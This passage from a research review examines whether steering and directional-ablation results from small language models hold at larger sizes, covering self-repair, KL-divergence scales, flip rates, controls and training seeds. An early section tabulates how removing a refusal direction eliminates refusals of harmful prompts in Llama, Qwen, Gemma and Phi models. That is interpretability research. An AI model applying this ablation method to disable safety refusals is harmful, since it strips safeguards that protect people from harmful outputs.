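A bigger problem with deep models is that one direction has to work for all the layers. Henry divided each model into stretches of layers over which the separation between a concept's two classes rises and falls, and compared the difference of means at the start of each stretch with the one at the end. The average cosine was only 0.285. Sampling noise explains little of this, because estimates from separate halves of the data had a cosine of about 0.97 in seven of the eight models Henry checked. That check used the layer where the separation is greatest, though, and estimates from the start of a stretch are probably noisier. At a cosine of 0.285, removing one direction reduces the component along the other by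 only 8%, the square of the cosine.

Armstrong and colleagues compared removing a single native direction at all layers with removing a separate native direction at each layer. The table shows the percentage of 64 harmful prompts that each model refused under each method and without ablation.

| Model | Layers | No ablation | One direction | One per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 73 | 36 | 14 |
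| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 91 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 32 | 94 | 12 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 89 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 86 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 89 | 0 (repetitive) | 0 (repetitive) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 89 | 34 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 64 | 23 | 0 |

The effect of removing a single direction depends more on model family than on size. Removal eliminates refusals in all three Gemma models. In the Llama models, it eliminates 51%, 42% and 62% of refusals, from the smallest model to the largest, with no steady trend. The effect weakens with size only in the Qwen models, where the figures are 95%, 91% and 64%. However, removing a separate direction at each layer eliminates all refusals in the largest Qwen model. A researcher who applied the single-direction method to Qwen2.5-1.5B and then to Qwen2.5-72B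 could therefore wrongly conclude that the larger model represents refusal differently.

Removing a separate direction at each layer brings the refusal rate to zero in all six models of 7 billion parameters or more, although Gemma-2-27B reaches zero only by producing repetitive text. Three of the four smaller models still refuse some prompts, so the small models are less predictable for this behaviour. Phi-3-mini refuses more with separate directions than with one, which Armstrong and colleagues do not explain. These results come from one random draw of the prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

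Arditi and colleagues still got strong effects from a single direction in Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they chose the best of many candidate directions in each model. In a deep model, this selection may make up for much of the effect lost by using only one direction.

### When later layers rebuild what was removed

If a direction v is removed at only one layer, later layers can recompute the information it carried from the rest of the activation and write it back, which is called self-repair. Removing v at every layer stops them from writing along v, but they can still write the same information along another direction.

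A deeper model has more layers that could do this, so removal near the end of the network should be more effective. Henry compared removal at the layer where the separation was greatest with removal just after the end of the stretch (or at the final layer, if the stretch ended there). The later removal reduced the separation at the final layer more in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept, or 69%. But compared with removal at other layers of similar depth, it reduced the separation more in only 53% of cases, which is about chance. So the advantage seems to come from the layer's depth rather than any other property of that layer. The table shows the results for 12 of the 29 models and each model's average cosine between the start and end of a stretch.

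| Model | Layers | Cosine, start to end | Concepts for which later removal worked better (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 12 | 0.10 | 1 |
| OPT-125M | 12 | 0.27 | 14 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.42 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0.31 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.23 | 17 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 48 | 0.24 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | 0.26 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 0.32 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.35 | 9 |
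| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.21 | 17 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 0.24 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.33 | 6 |

Neither column changes steadily with size. The first three models have almost the same size and depth, but later removal worked better for 1, 14 and 5 concepts respectively. In the two models with 48 layers, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-14B, it worked better for 17 and 6 concepts. Over all 29 models, later removal worked better in 47% of cases below 500 million parameters, 80% between 500 million and 3 billion, and 72% above 3 billion. The first version of Henry's preprint described a threshold at around 400 to 500 million parameters, but the second withdraws that claim, and the variation among the small models supports the withdrawal. These percentages show only which layer is the better place to remove a direction, not whether removal has a stronger effect in small or large models.

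Removing the direction increased the separation at the final layer for 12 of 17 concepts in GPT-2 small and 10 of 17 in GPT-2 medium. Henry attributes this overshoot to the GPT-2 family, but it never occurred in the other 27 models, which include GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL as well as OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, which are about as small as GPT-2 small. The overshoot therefore seems to occur only in the smaller GPT-2 models. One possible cause is that later layers overcompensate for the removal, though Henry does not establish a mechanism. GPT-2 small is one of the most convenient models to study, but it is a poor proxy for this kind of experiment.

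Henry tested repair more directly in three models by removing directions from every possible combination of sites, with one site for each stretch of layers. In 37 of the 42 model-concept pairs with at least two sites, removing the direction only at the earlier sites also reduced the separation at the last site, so later layers did not fully rebuild it.

In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, removing the direction at all the sites together never reduced the final separation more than removing it at the best single site. In Qwen2.5-7B, removal at all the sites reduced the separation more for 13 of 16 concepts. Repair could explain the result in the first two models. A simpler explanation is that Henry estimated all the directions in the unedited model, and an early removal changes the activations that reach later sites, so the later directions may no longer fit. Under either explanation, GPT-2 XL, with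 1.5 billion parameters, behaved like Pythia-6.9B, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as Pythia-6.9B, behaved differently. Three models are too few to establish whether repair increases with size, but these results give no sign that it does.

### Apparent size effects that come from too little data

Removing a direction can also have a weak effect in a larger model because the researcher used too few prompts. In an early run of Henry's comparison of layers, with fewer than 250 pairs of texts per concept, OPT-6.7B had one of the worst results. Removal at a later layer worked better for only 7 of 17 concepts. With 250 pairs, it worked better for 13, which is above the average for all models. Someone who compared only the early result with those of the smaller OPT models could have concluded that something changes near 7 billion parameters.

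Even 250 pairs were too few for Gemma-2-2B, where directions estimated from separate halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.76. In a companion paper, Henry tested whether a classifier could still separate the two classes after the estimated direction was removed. In GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.64. In Gemma-2-2B it stayed at 0.95, so the removal took away almost nothing the classifier needed. Henry estimates that an equally stable direction requires about 15 times as many pairs in Gemma-2-2B as in GPT-2, because the difference between the classes varies along many more directions from pair to pair.

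Yet Armstrong and colleagues needed only 128 prompts per class to find a single direction whose removal eliminated refusals in the chat version of the same model. A model can therefore have an easily removable direction for one behaviour while its directions for other concepts are too poorly estimated to test. A study that compares one concept in one small and one large model can't separate the effect of size from this difference in difficulty between concepts.

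### What the literature as a whole says about size

A 2025 survey of representation engineering, the field that reads and edits models through their activations, looked at four papers that compared model sizes and found no clear link between size and how easily a model can be steered. This is evidence against a general rule that larger models are harder to steer. But four papers is a small sample, and opposite trends in different model families could cancel out. For example, the depth at which refusal steering works shifts in opposite directions in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 as the models get larger.

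The finding is also weaker evidence about removal than about addition. For example, a survey of steering could count Gemma-2-27B as a success, because only removal makes its text repetitive. The removal experiments don't show a steady decline with size either. Individual models remain a concern, because one such as Gemma-2-27B can fail in a way that nobody could have predicted from smaller models in its family or from other models of similar size.

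## Why the same KL divergence means different things at different sizes

The repetitive text that Gemma-2-27B writes after ablation is easy to notice. Researchers measure subtler side effects by KL divergence. Suppose removing a sentiment direction produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats in GPT-2 small and 0.02 nats in Llama-3.1-8B. The removal may have done less damage in the larger model, but the difference could also come from computing KL in different ways, or from equal disturbances in two models that differ in how confident their predictions are.

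### What a reported value leaves open

KL depends on which distribution comes first. Most steering and ablation studies put the original model first, so each token is weighted by its probability before the intervention. The order hardly matters for small changes but matters a lot for large ones. In the earlier example, where the probabilities change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, KL is 0.027 nats with the original first and 0.029 with the changed model first. If one token's probability instead falls from 0.99 to 0.5 and another's rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the two values are 0.64 and 1.61 nats.

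Studies also differ in which tokens they score. Sadeghi and Becker score only the next token after each neutral sentence, while *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) uses a span of 16 tokens. Suppose an intervention produces a KL divergence of 0.40 nats at the first token of a response and 0.02 at each of the next 15. The average over the 16 tokens is 0.044. If the limit for acceptable damage is 0.1 nats, the intervention exceeds it when only the first token is scored, but not when all 16 are averaged.

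When researchers measure KL divergence over more than one token, they also have to choose which text to score. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, removed attention heads rather than directions. They let the original model write a response, then had both the original and the ablated model predict each token of it. This technique, called teacher forcing, gives both models the same context at every step, whereas their contexts would soon differ if each continued its own text. But the ablated model never has to continue from its own mistakes, so a tendency to repeat itself, like Gemma-2-27B's, may barely show.

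The baseline for KL divergence may also be a modified model rather than the original. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) passes activations through a sparse approximation before steering them. It measures KL against the model with the approximation in place but no steering, and separately reports how much the approximation itself degrades the model.

Some studies merge unlikely tokens to save memory, which can lower KL but not raise it. Merging the second and third tokens in the three-token example lowers KL from 0.027 to 0.022. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) kept the 64 most likely tokens and merged the rest. Using the full vocabulary raised KL by 0.3% in the median case, but by 11% or more in one case out of 20.

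The unit and the method of estimation can make a far bigger difference. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* reports a median KL of 0.44 bits per byte of text after compressing a model's weights to 8 bits each, and 0.49 at 4 bits. A token of English text is about four bytes long, so these are roughly 1.2 and 1.4 nats per token. For simple rounding of the weights, Felicio found medians of 0.0009 nats per token at 8 bits and 0.108 at 4 bits. The first study's figure is more than a thousand times as high at 8 bits and about 13 times as high at 4.

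The two studies used different models and compression methods, but the way they estimated KL probably explains much of the gap. Felicio compared the two models' probabilities token by token. The other study estimated KL from the total log-probability that each model assigns to 10,000 fixed texts, so errors that add up over a long text can greatly affect the result.

The choice of scale affects whether an ablation with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats per token seems harmless. By the first study's scale, that divergence is only about a third of the difference between two 410-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different random seeds (about 0.1 bits per byte). By Felicio's scale, it is about as disruptive as rounding every weight to 4 bits. A KL value is therefore best compared with others from the same procedure.

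### What a small change costs

Even an identical procedure can give different values for the same disturbance. The reason lies in how a model turns its scores into probabilities.

Before computing probabilities, a model gives each token i a score zᵢ, its logit. The probability pᵢ is proportional to the exponential of zᵢ. If an intervention changes each logit by Δᵢ, the new probabilities are

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(Δᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(Δⱼ)

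Putting this into the KL formula gives

D(P‖Q) = ln( Σⱼ pⱼ exp(Δⱼ) ) − Σⱼ pⱼΔⱼ

For small changes, the first term is about the mean of Δ under the original probabilities plus half its variance. The second term subtracts the mean, so only the variance remains:

D(P‖Q) ≈ ½ ( Σⱼ pⱼΔⱼ² − (Σⱼ pⱼΔⱼ)² ) = ½ ΔᵀFΔ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

F is the covariance matrix of the token indicator, a vector with a 1 for the token the model samples and a 0 for every other token. *JuDi* (2026) derives the same expression with the two distributions in the other order, so the order hardly matters for small changes. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) notes that adding the same amount to every logit does not change KL. KL depends on how unevenly the logits move, and mostly on the logits of tokens that were already fairly likely.

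With only two tokens, F comes down to p(1 − p). If the gap between their logits changes by s, then

D(P‖Q) ≈ ½ p(1 − p)s²

A logit shift of 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 0.031 nats when the leading token has a probability of 0.5, both by the formula and by exact calculation. When the same shift lowers a probability of 0.95, the formula gives 0.006 nats and the exact value is 0.007. KL is between four and five times as high in the less confident model, although the logits have moved equally far.

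The table extends the example to larger shifts, all of them against the leading token. The approximate values come from the formula.

| Logit shift | KL at p = 0.5, exact | KL at p = 0.5, approximate | KL at p = 0.95, exact | KL at p = 0.95, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 3.31 | 8.00 | 4.61 | 1.52 |

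The confident model's advantage disappears as the shift grows, and at a shift of 8 its KL is higher than the other model's. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives an exact formula that helps explain this, in which F varies along the path from the old logits to the new ones instead of staying at its starting value. As the shift pushes a probability of 0.95 down towards 0.5, p(1 − p) rises from 0.05 to 0.25, so each further step adds more to the KL. A model that starts at 0.5 already has the maximum p(1 − p). A confident model therefore has a lower KL only as long as the intervention doesn't overturn its predictions.

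### From activations to logits

An intervention changes an activation, and the layers above turn that change into a change in the logits. For a small push αv, the logits change by about αJv, where the matrix J holds the change in each logit per unit of change in each entry of the activation. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) and *FishBack* (2026) both combine this with the formula above:

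D(P‖Q) ≈ ½ α² vᵀJᵀFJv

*FishBack* adds that the formula is reliable only within a certain radius of the original activation. In directional ablation, α is −(h·v), so the KL divergence grows with the square of the component that the ablation removes.

The formula predicts that KL quadruples when the push doubles. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) had expected a linear increase in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, where they added vectors for successful reasoning at the middle layer of several models. KL rose quadratically with the strength of the push in Pythia-2.8B, on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something, and in Mistral-7B, on simple deduction puzzles. The curve looked quite different for Mistral-7B on grade-school maths problems.

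At very high strengths, KL should grow linearly. Once the intervention has nearly ruled out the leading token, each further unit of logit shift adds about that token's original probability to KL. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) fit straight lines to KL under strong steering, with some values above 12 nats, but it used only three strengths per case, and the slopes differed fivefold between cases. The same strength can therefore fall in the quadratic range in one model and in the linear range in another, so researchers need to test several strengths to compare two models fairly.

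### What model size changes

Every factor in the formula can differ between a proxy and a target.

**Confidence.** Larger models in a family usually give the right token more probability. GPT-2 medium, for example, has a lower next-token loss than GPT-2 small. As a result, the same small change in logits tends to produce a lower KL in the larger model. Chat training and the choice of text also affect confidence. Most tokens in a worked maths solution are nearly certain, whereas in an encyclopedia article several next words are often plausible. If a researcher measures KL on one kind of text for the small model and another for the large model, the difference in text can affect the result more than the difference in size.

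GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and recent models have far larger ones. The extra tokens add little to KL directly, since a few likely tokens account for nearly all of it. But a larger vocabulary tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which changes the KL per token. If an intervention produces a total KL of 25 nats over a passage, that is 0.100 nats per token for a model that splits the passage into 250 tokens and 0.114 for one that splits it into 220. Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the passage avoids this problem.

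Activations are thousands of times as long in Gemma-3-12B as in Llama-3.1-8B. The two models are similar in size, so the difference comes from the model family. Activation length matters more when adding a direction than when ablating one. The component that ablation removes grows in proportion to the activation, so the rescaling before each layer would cancel the effect of a uniform increase in length.

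*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved activations just after the first layer step by step from their values on one prompt to their values on another, and recorded how the output changed. The output stayed nearly constant over a wide region, then changed sharply at a boundary. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and in those trained for longer. If the same is true at the layers where researchers ablate directions, removing a direction from a large model would barely change the output on most prompts, but would change it a lot on the few where the removal crosses a boundary.

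KL divergence depends on the direction of a change to an activation as well as its size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Gurnee, who replaced an early activation with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect copy of it. This raised KL more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction.

These factors can work against each other, so we can't tell from higher confidence alone whether KL falls with size. In the two-token case, raising one token's probability from 0.5 to 0.95 divides the KL from a small logit change by about five. If the same ablation moved the logits 2.3 times as far in the larger model, the two effects would cancel. The larger model could therefore be disturbed more internally and still show the same KL.

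Højer and colleagues found that models of different sizes responded differently to the same intervention strength. They leave open whether larger models are more robust or whether one changed layer makes up a smaller part of a deeper network. Their experiment can't separate size from other causes, because the Pythia models and Mistral-7B were given different tasks and only Mistral-7B had instruction training.

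### How many decisions change

The flip rate is the share of positions at which a model's most likely token changes. It is a more concrete measure than KL divergence, which can't be read directly as an amount of damage. Felicio measured both in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on five sets of text.

For a given model and set of text, the flip rate grew roughly with the square root of KL. This follows from the small-change formula. A disturbance of size ε moves the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, and the share of positions where they swap order also grows in proportion to ε, while KL grows with ε². The average fitted exponent was between 0.48 and 0.53 on each set of text, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. The pattern held up to a KL of about 0.25 nats, above which flips grew faster.

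The flip rate per unit of √KL varied much more, from 0.130 to 0.565 over the 54 combinations of model and text. At a KL of 0.04 nats, where √KL is 0.2, this range corresponds to flip rates from 2.6% to 11.3%. A proxy and a target with the same KL could therefore differ fourfold in how many of their decisions changed.

The study doesn't report whether this ratio rises or falls with parameter count. In each of nine models, changing only the text changed the ratio by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, and the four sets of text ranked in the same order in every model. So the square-root relation seems to hold across sizes, but researchers have to measure the ratio again for each model and text.

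Most of the variation comes from averaging. Suppose KL is 0.04 at every position in one text, while in another it is 0.40 at a tenth of the positions and zero elsewhere. Both texts have an average KL of 0.04. The average of √KL, which tracks flips more closely, is 0.2 in the first text and 0.063 in the second, so the second would have only about a third as many flips. Maths solutions resemble the second text, since a few uncertain tokens account for most of their divergence.

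Total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, avoids most of this problem. A change in probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives a total variation of 0.1. In Felicio's data, the flip rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of the copies. Felicio also compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The copy with more flips had the lower KL in 10.8% of these pairs, but the lower total variation in only 1.3%. Total variation is therefore the better figure to report next to KL when comparing a small model with a large one.

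Ablating a direction, though, may cause more or fewer flips than compression does at the same KL. Felicio found that compression methods shift the gaps between leading tokens much as random noise does, whereas researchers choose a direction because it affects particular tokens, such as positive and negative words. Of the nine kinds of disturbance, only the removal of whole layers clearly departed from the common curve, causing about 5% fewer flips than the others. That difference is small, but layer removal is arguably the closest of the nine to an ablation.

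### What a low average can hide

Ablation studies often report the average KL on harmless or neutral prompts. Suppose an ablation produces a KL of 0.01 nats on 990 prompts and 3 nats on the other 10. The average is 0.04, well under a limit of 0.1, but the model's answers to those 10 prompts may be useless.

A flip in the leading token can also add very little to the average KL. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) show in *ProvenAI* that if a model gives its leading token a probability of at least 1 − ε and the leading token then changes, KL at that position must be at least 2(½ − ε)² nats. For a probability of 0.95, this minimum is 0.405 nats, so one such flip in every 100 tokens needs to add only about 0.004 nats to the average. At that rate, a maths solution of 200 tokens would have two confident tokens replaced, and one wrong digit is enough to spoil the answer. A high KL doesn't show that the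 leading token changed, because KL can also rise without such a change.

The test prompts may not cover the damaged behaviour. If removing a direction made a model unable to answer in Danish, KL on English prompts could stay near zero. This risk is greater when the target is larger than the proxy, because a larger model can usually do more things that a set of neutral prompts doesn't cover. A small average KL in the proxy doesn't measure damage to abilities that only the target has.

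Even on the text where researchers measure KL, two changes to a model can have equal KL values and very different effects on performance, because KL measures how far the predictions moved but not whether they moved towards worse answers. Felicio describes two methods of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B that both produced a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on grade-school maths problems and changed nearly the same share of tokens. One lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

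### Comparing models at the same KL

Many steering studies now use a KL budget. They adjust the strength of each intervention until KL on neutral text reaches a fixed value before comparing the effects on behaviour. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* chose budgets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 nats per token before looking at any test scores. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses a KL limit to scale a single steering vector.

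Matching directions by KL divergence is a stricter control than giving them all the same length. Luo and colleagues tested a direction against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, in Qwen3-14B. They adjusted every direction to produce a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. The real direction shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.2 logits on average. None of 320 random directions matched this, but one in 20 reached at least 2.3 logits, more than half the real effect. Even a random direction can therefore change behaviour noticeably at equal KL. Matching by KL also corrects for the weaker effect of random directions in wider models.

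Ablation has no strength to adjust in its usual form, but researchers can remove only a fraction β of the component:

h' = h − β(h·v)v

For small changes, KL grows with β². If full removal produces a KL of 0.20 nats in the target and 0.05 in the proxy, removing half of the component in the target would lower its KL to about 0.05 as well. Comparing the models at this matched KL shows how much of the behaviour each one loses for the same side effect. It can't show whether full removal is safe in the target, because only half of the component is removed there.

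Sadeghi and Becker set a separate KL budget for each model and concept, which is enough to compare directions within a model. Comparing models of different sizes requires one budget, with the same prompts, token positions and unit for every model. Even then, they note, equal KL on neutral text need not mean equal disruption of a task. Suppose two models both reach 0.05 nats and lose the target behaviour equally, but only the larger one also gets worse at arithmetic. The ablation would seem equally selective in both if judged by KL alone. Testing both models on tasks that the ablation should not affect would show the difference.

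## What evidence would justify trusting a small-model result at 7B and above

Each of the three meanings of transfer needs its own evidence. To show that a proxy's vector works in the target, a researcher has to carry it over and compare it with the target's native direction. To show that the recipe works, the researcher only has to rerun the extraction in the target. To show that the finding holds, the researcher has to repeat the ablation and measure both the lost behaviour and the side effects.

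All of this evidence comes from running the larger model. A small-model result alone can only make a claim about the larger model more or less likely. A test on one 7-billion-parameter model supports a claim about that model only. The claim that a result holds at 7 billion parameters and above includes models that nobody has tested, so it depends on how the effect changes with size.

### A test in eight steps

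Suppose ablating a sentiment direction lowers a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on film reviews, and a researcher claims the same will happen in a 7-billion-parameter model. The table lists the steps for testing this claim and the result at each step that would refute it. The third step is necessary only if the claim is about the vector itself.

| Step | Result that would defeat the claim |
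|---|---|
| Confirm that both models show the behaviour | The proxy lacks it (if only the target lacks it, the claim is untested) |
| Rerun the extraction in the target | No native direction works at any layer or strength |
| Compare the carried direction with the native one | The carried direction falls short by more than a margin set in advance |
| Run random, orthogonal and mapped-random controls | A control has nearly the same effect as the real direction |
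| Sweep layer and strength in both models | The effect disappears on prompts that played no part in choosing the settings |
| Compare the models at one KL budget and score unrelated tasks | The target keeps the behaviour at that budget, or its unrelated scores fall |
| Repeat over prompt draws and, where possible, training seeds | The effect appears in some draws or seeds and not in others |
| Record a prediction for a larger model, then run it | The result falls outside the predicted range |

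The first two steps need thresholds. Armstrong and colleagues kept a target model in their ablation tests only if removing its own direction lowered refusals by at least 30 percentage points and left at most half of its responses degenerate. They counted a response as degenerate if it had fewer than three words or if fewer than 30% of its words were distinct. However, a model that fails the second condition is evidence against the claim that removal does little other damage, so a test of that claim has to include it.

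A direction that is the same across two sets of prompts may still belong to a neighbouring concept. *From Stories to Features* (2026) checks for this with 1,036 concepts in three models. It builds two vectors for each concept, each from 500 stories per end of a contrast such as warmth and coldness. It compares each vector with the nearest other concept's vector from the opposite half of the stories, so that shared noise can't make two concepts seem alike. Every concept's distance from its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times its estimated noise. If that ratio were close to 1 in the target model, a researcher couldn't tell which of the two concepts an ablation had removed.

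A direction carried over from a small model can have the same effect as the large model's own direction and still be a different vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that geometrically different vectors steered equally well. Equal effects therefore show that the carried vector works, but not that the small and large models represent the concept in the same way.

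Comparing the vectors by cosine similarity helps only if the cosine is large. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions as 1/√d, which is about 0.016 at a width of 4,096. A cosine of 0.05 between two directions is more than three standard deviations from zero, so it is unlikely to be chance, but removing one direction takes away only 0.25% of the component along the other.

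### What the controls rule out

An orthogonal control is a random direction at right angles to the native one. In a wide model, it hardly differs from an ordinary random control, because a random direction is already almost at right angles to the native one.

The most important control for directions carried from a small model to a larger one is the mapped-random control, which sends a random direction from the small model through the same map as the real direction. This control is needed because a map fitted on task prompts can produce much of the effect by itself.

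The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. Henry used ten for each concept and model. A direction with no special effect would beat all ten with a probability of 1 in 11, or 9%. Lowering that probability to 5% takes 19 random directions, and lowering it to 1% takes 99. Henry could make up for using only ten with 472 comparisons, but a study of one concept in two models has too few comparisons to do the same.

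Comparing a direction with one for a related concept is a stricter test than comparing it with a random direction. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) count a direction for Paris as specific only if it makes words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo direction does the reverse, and random directions don't have this effect.

### Layer, strength and side effects

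Wu and colleagues also show how the choice of layer and strength can make model size seem to matter. They steered Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When they multiplied each model's raw difference of means by the same number and measured the probability of one word, steering seemed to have a stronger effect in larger models. But the length of the difference ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the activations, so the models were not steered with comparable strength.

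They then scaled the push to each model's activations and required the effect to be specific to the concept. The table shows the percentage of concepts that passed. For the first row, the researchers fixed the depth at two-thirds and used one strength. For the second, they used some of 24 concepts to choose the layer and strength, then scored the rest. The rows use different sets of concepts, so only their overall patterns are comparable.

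| Settings | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 50 | 88 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Chosen on other concepts | 71 | 100 | 79 | 79 | 75 |

In the second row, steering works at every model size, with no clear trend. A researcher who saw only the first row could conclude that steering becomes unreliable in larger models. The best layer was at about 80% of the depth in every model, so the fixed setting missed it each time.

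The absence of a clear trend doesn't show that size has no effect. The average effect, measured as a change in log-probability, rose by 0.31 with each doubling of size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). Size doubles about 4.5 times between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, so the interval is consistent with anything from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3 across that range. To show that an effect stays the same, a researcher has to choose a margin first, say 10 percentage points, and then show that the whole interval lies within it.

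Even that interval may be too narrow. In a second analysis, Wu and colleagues used three test prompts per concept instead of six and found the same slope, but with an interval from −2.87 to 4.05. They attribute the wider interval to the smaller number of prompts. But halving the prompts should widen the interval by at most about 40%, and this one is eight times as wide as the first.

The sweep has to cover several steering strengths because success usually rises with strength and then falls as the text deteriorates. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found this pattern in three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, and the useful range of strengths varied widely between concepts and prompts.

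For the final comparison, the researcher sets both models to the same KL budget. Dividing the effect by the KL divergence is a poor substitute because the ratio favours weak interventions. For small pushes, the effect grows in proportion to the strength of the push, while KL grows with its square. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B. A direction for continents raised the probability of the target word by 19.8 percentage points at a KL divergence of 0.059 nats, while a direction for odd and even numbers raised it by 0.6 points at 0.002 nats. Billa's ratio is 3.3 for the first and 3.4 for the second, although the second hardly steers the model.

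An average effect can also hide prompts on which the intervention shifts answers the wrong way, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the share of such prompts. Suppose a direction shifts answers by 10 percentage points on average in both the proxy and the target, but moves 5% of prompts the wrong way in the proxy and 40% in the target. The direction would be much less reliable in the target.

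### Prompt draws and training seeds

Repeating the extraction with new prompts matters for the small model as well as the large one. When Armstrong and colleagues steered with directions extracted from only 16 prompts per class, the weakest draw of prompts did worst in Llama-3.2-1B, the target model with the smallest native effect.

Using equal numbers of prompts doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *What's the plan?* (2026) steered the rhymes that Gemma 3 models write and found that extra prompts mostly helped the less capable models, while the most capable ones needed only a few, sometimes a single pair. With few prompts, a direction could therefore seem to work only above a certain size. The noise formula for wide models predicts the opposite, that wider models need more prompts, so a researcher can't assume which model needs more. The safest approach is to add prompts for each model until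 the result stops changing.

The random seed used in training is another source of variation. It determines the initial values of the parameters and, usually, the order of the training text. Two models trained in the same way from different seeds can behave differently, but most studies test only one model at each size.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured how much the seed matters. They extended the Pythia suite to ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at 410 million, where the training loss had spiked. But models with similar accuracy often chose different answers. On two sets of science questions, their agreement (Cohen's κ) was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four options chosen equally often, that means giving the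 same answer to about 62% of the questions.

Classifiers trained on the models' activations gave more consistent results. For seven language tasks, including sentiment, their scores rose and levelled off during training in nearly the same way at all five model sizes, with an average correlation between sizes of 0.99. Part of that agreement is to be expected, because any two measures that rise early and then stay flat will correlate highly. The researchers didn't ablate any directions, so the experiment shows only that the information can be read from the activations, not whether the models use it.

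These models would be well suited to measuring how much an ablation's effect varies with the seed. Suppose ten seeds at 410 million parameters gave effects with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If the variation is the same in larger models, the difference in effect between one 410-million-parameter model and one 6.9-billion-parameter model would have a standard deviation of 6 × √2 ≈ 8.5 points from the seeds alone. A 10-point gap between them would then be weak evidence that size matters.

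Only two of the suite's five sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, are in the proxy range, and none is near 7 billion. van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten Llama-2-7B models from different seeds but did not release the checkpoints. Researchers can therefore estimate variation between seeds in small proxies, but usually have to assume it is similar in the target.

### Why size ladders are better than mixed models

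A size ladder is a set of models from one family that differ in size but were trained alike. Pythia is the cleanest example, with ten models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. These models had no chat training, so they are better for testing sentiment directions than refusal directions. Qwen3 has many sizes above and below 7 billion parameters. Gemma 2 has only three sizes, at about 2, 9 and 27 billion, so an unusual result in one of them can change the trend.

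No series of models fully isolates the effect of size. Wu and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 models come from separate training runs and may differ in data and training recipe. A trend across them may therefore reflect those differences rather than parameter count.

Comparing GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and Llama-3.1-8B gives much weaker evidence than comparing several sizes of one family, because the family changes along with the size. Suppose an ablation has effects of 20%, 62% and 78% in the three models. The effect could grow with size, or size could do nothing and each family could have its own typical effect. With one model per family, both explanations fit the three numbers, and testing more prompts wouldn't show which is right. A researcher needs at least two sizes within a family to see a change with size, and a second family to check that the change isn't specific to the first.

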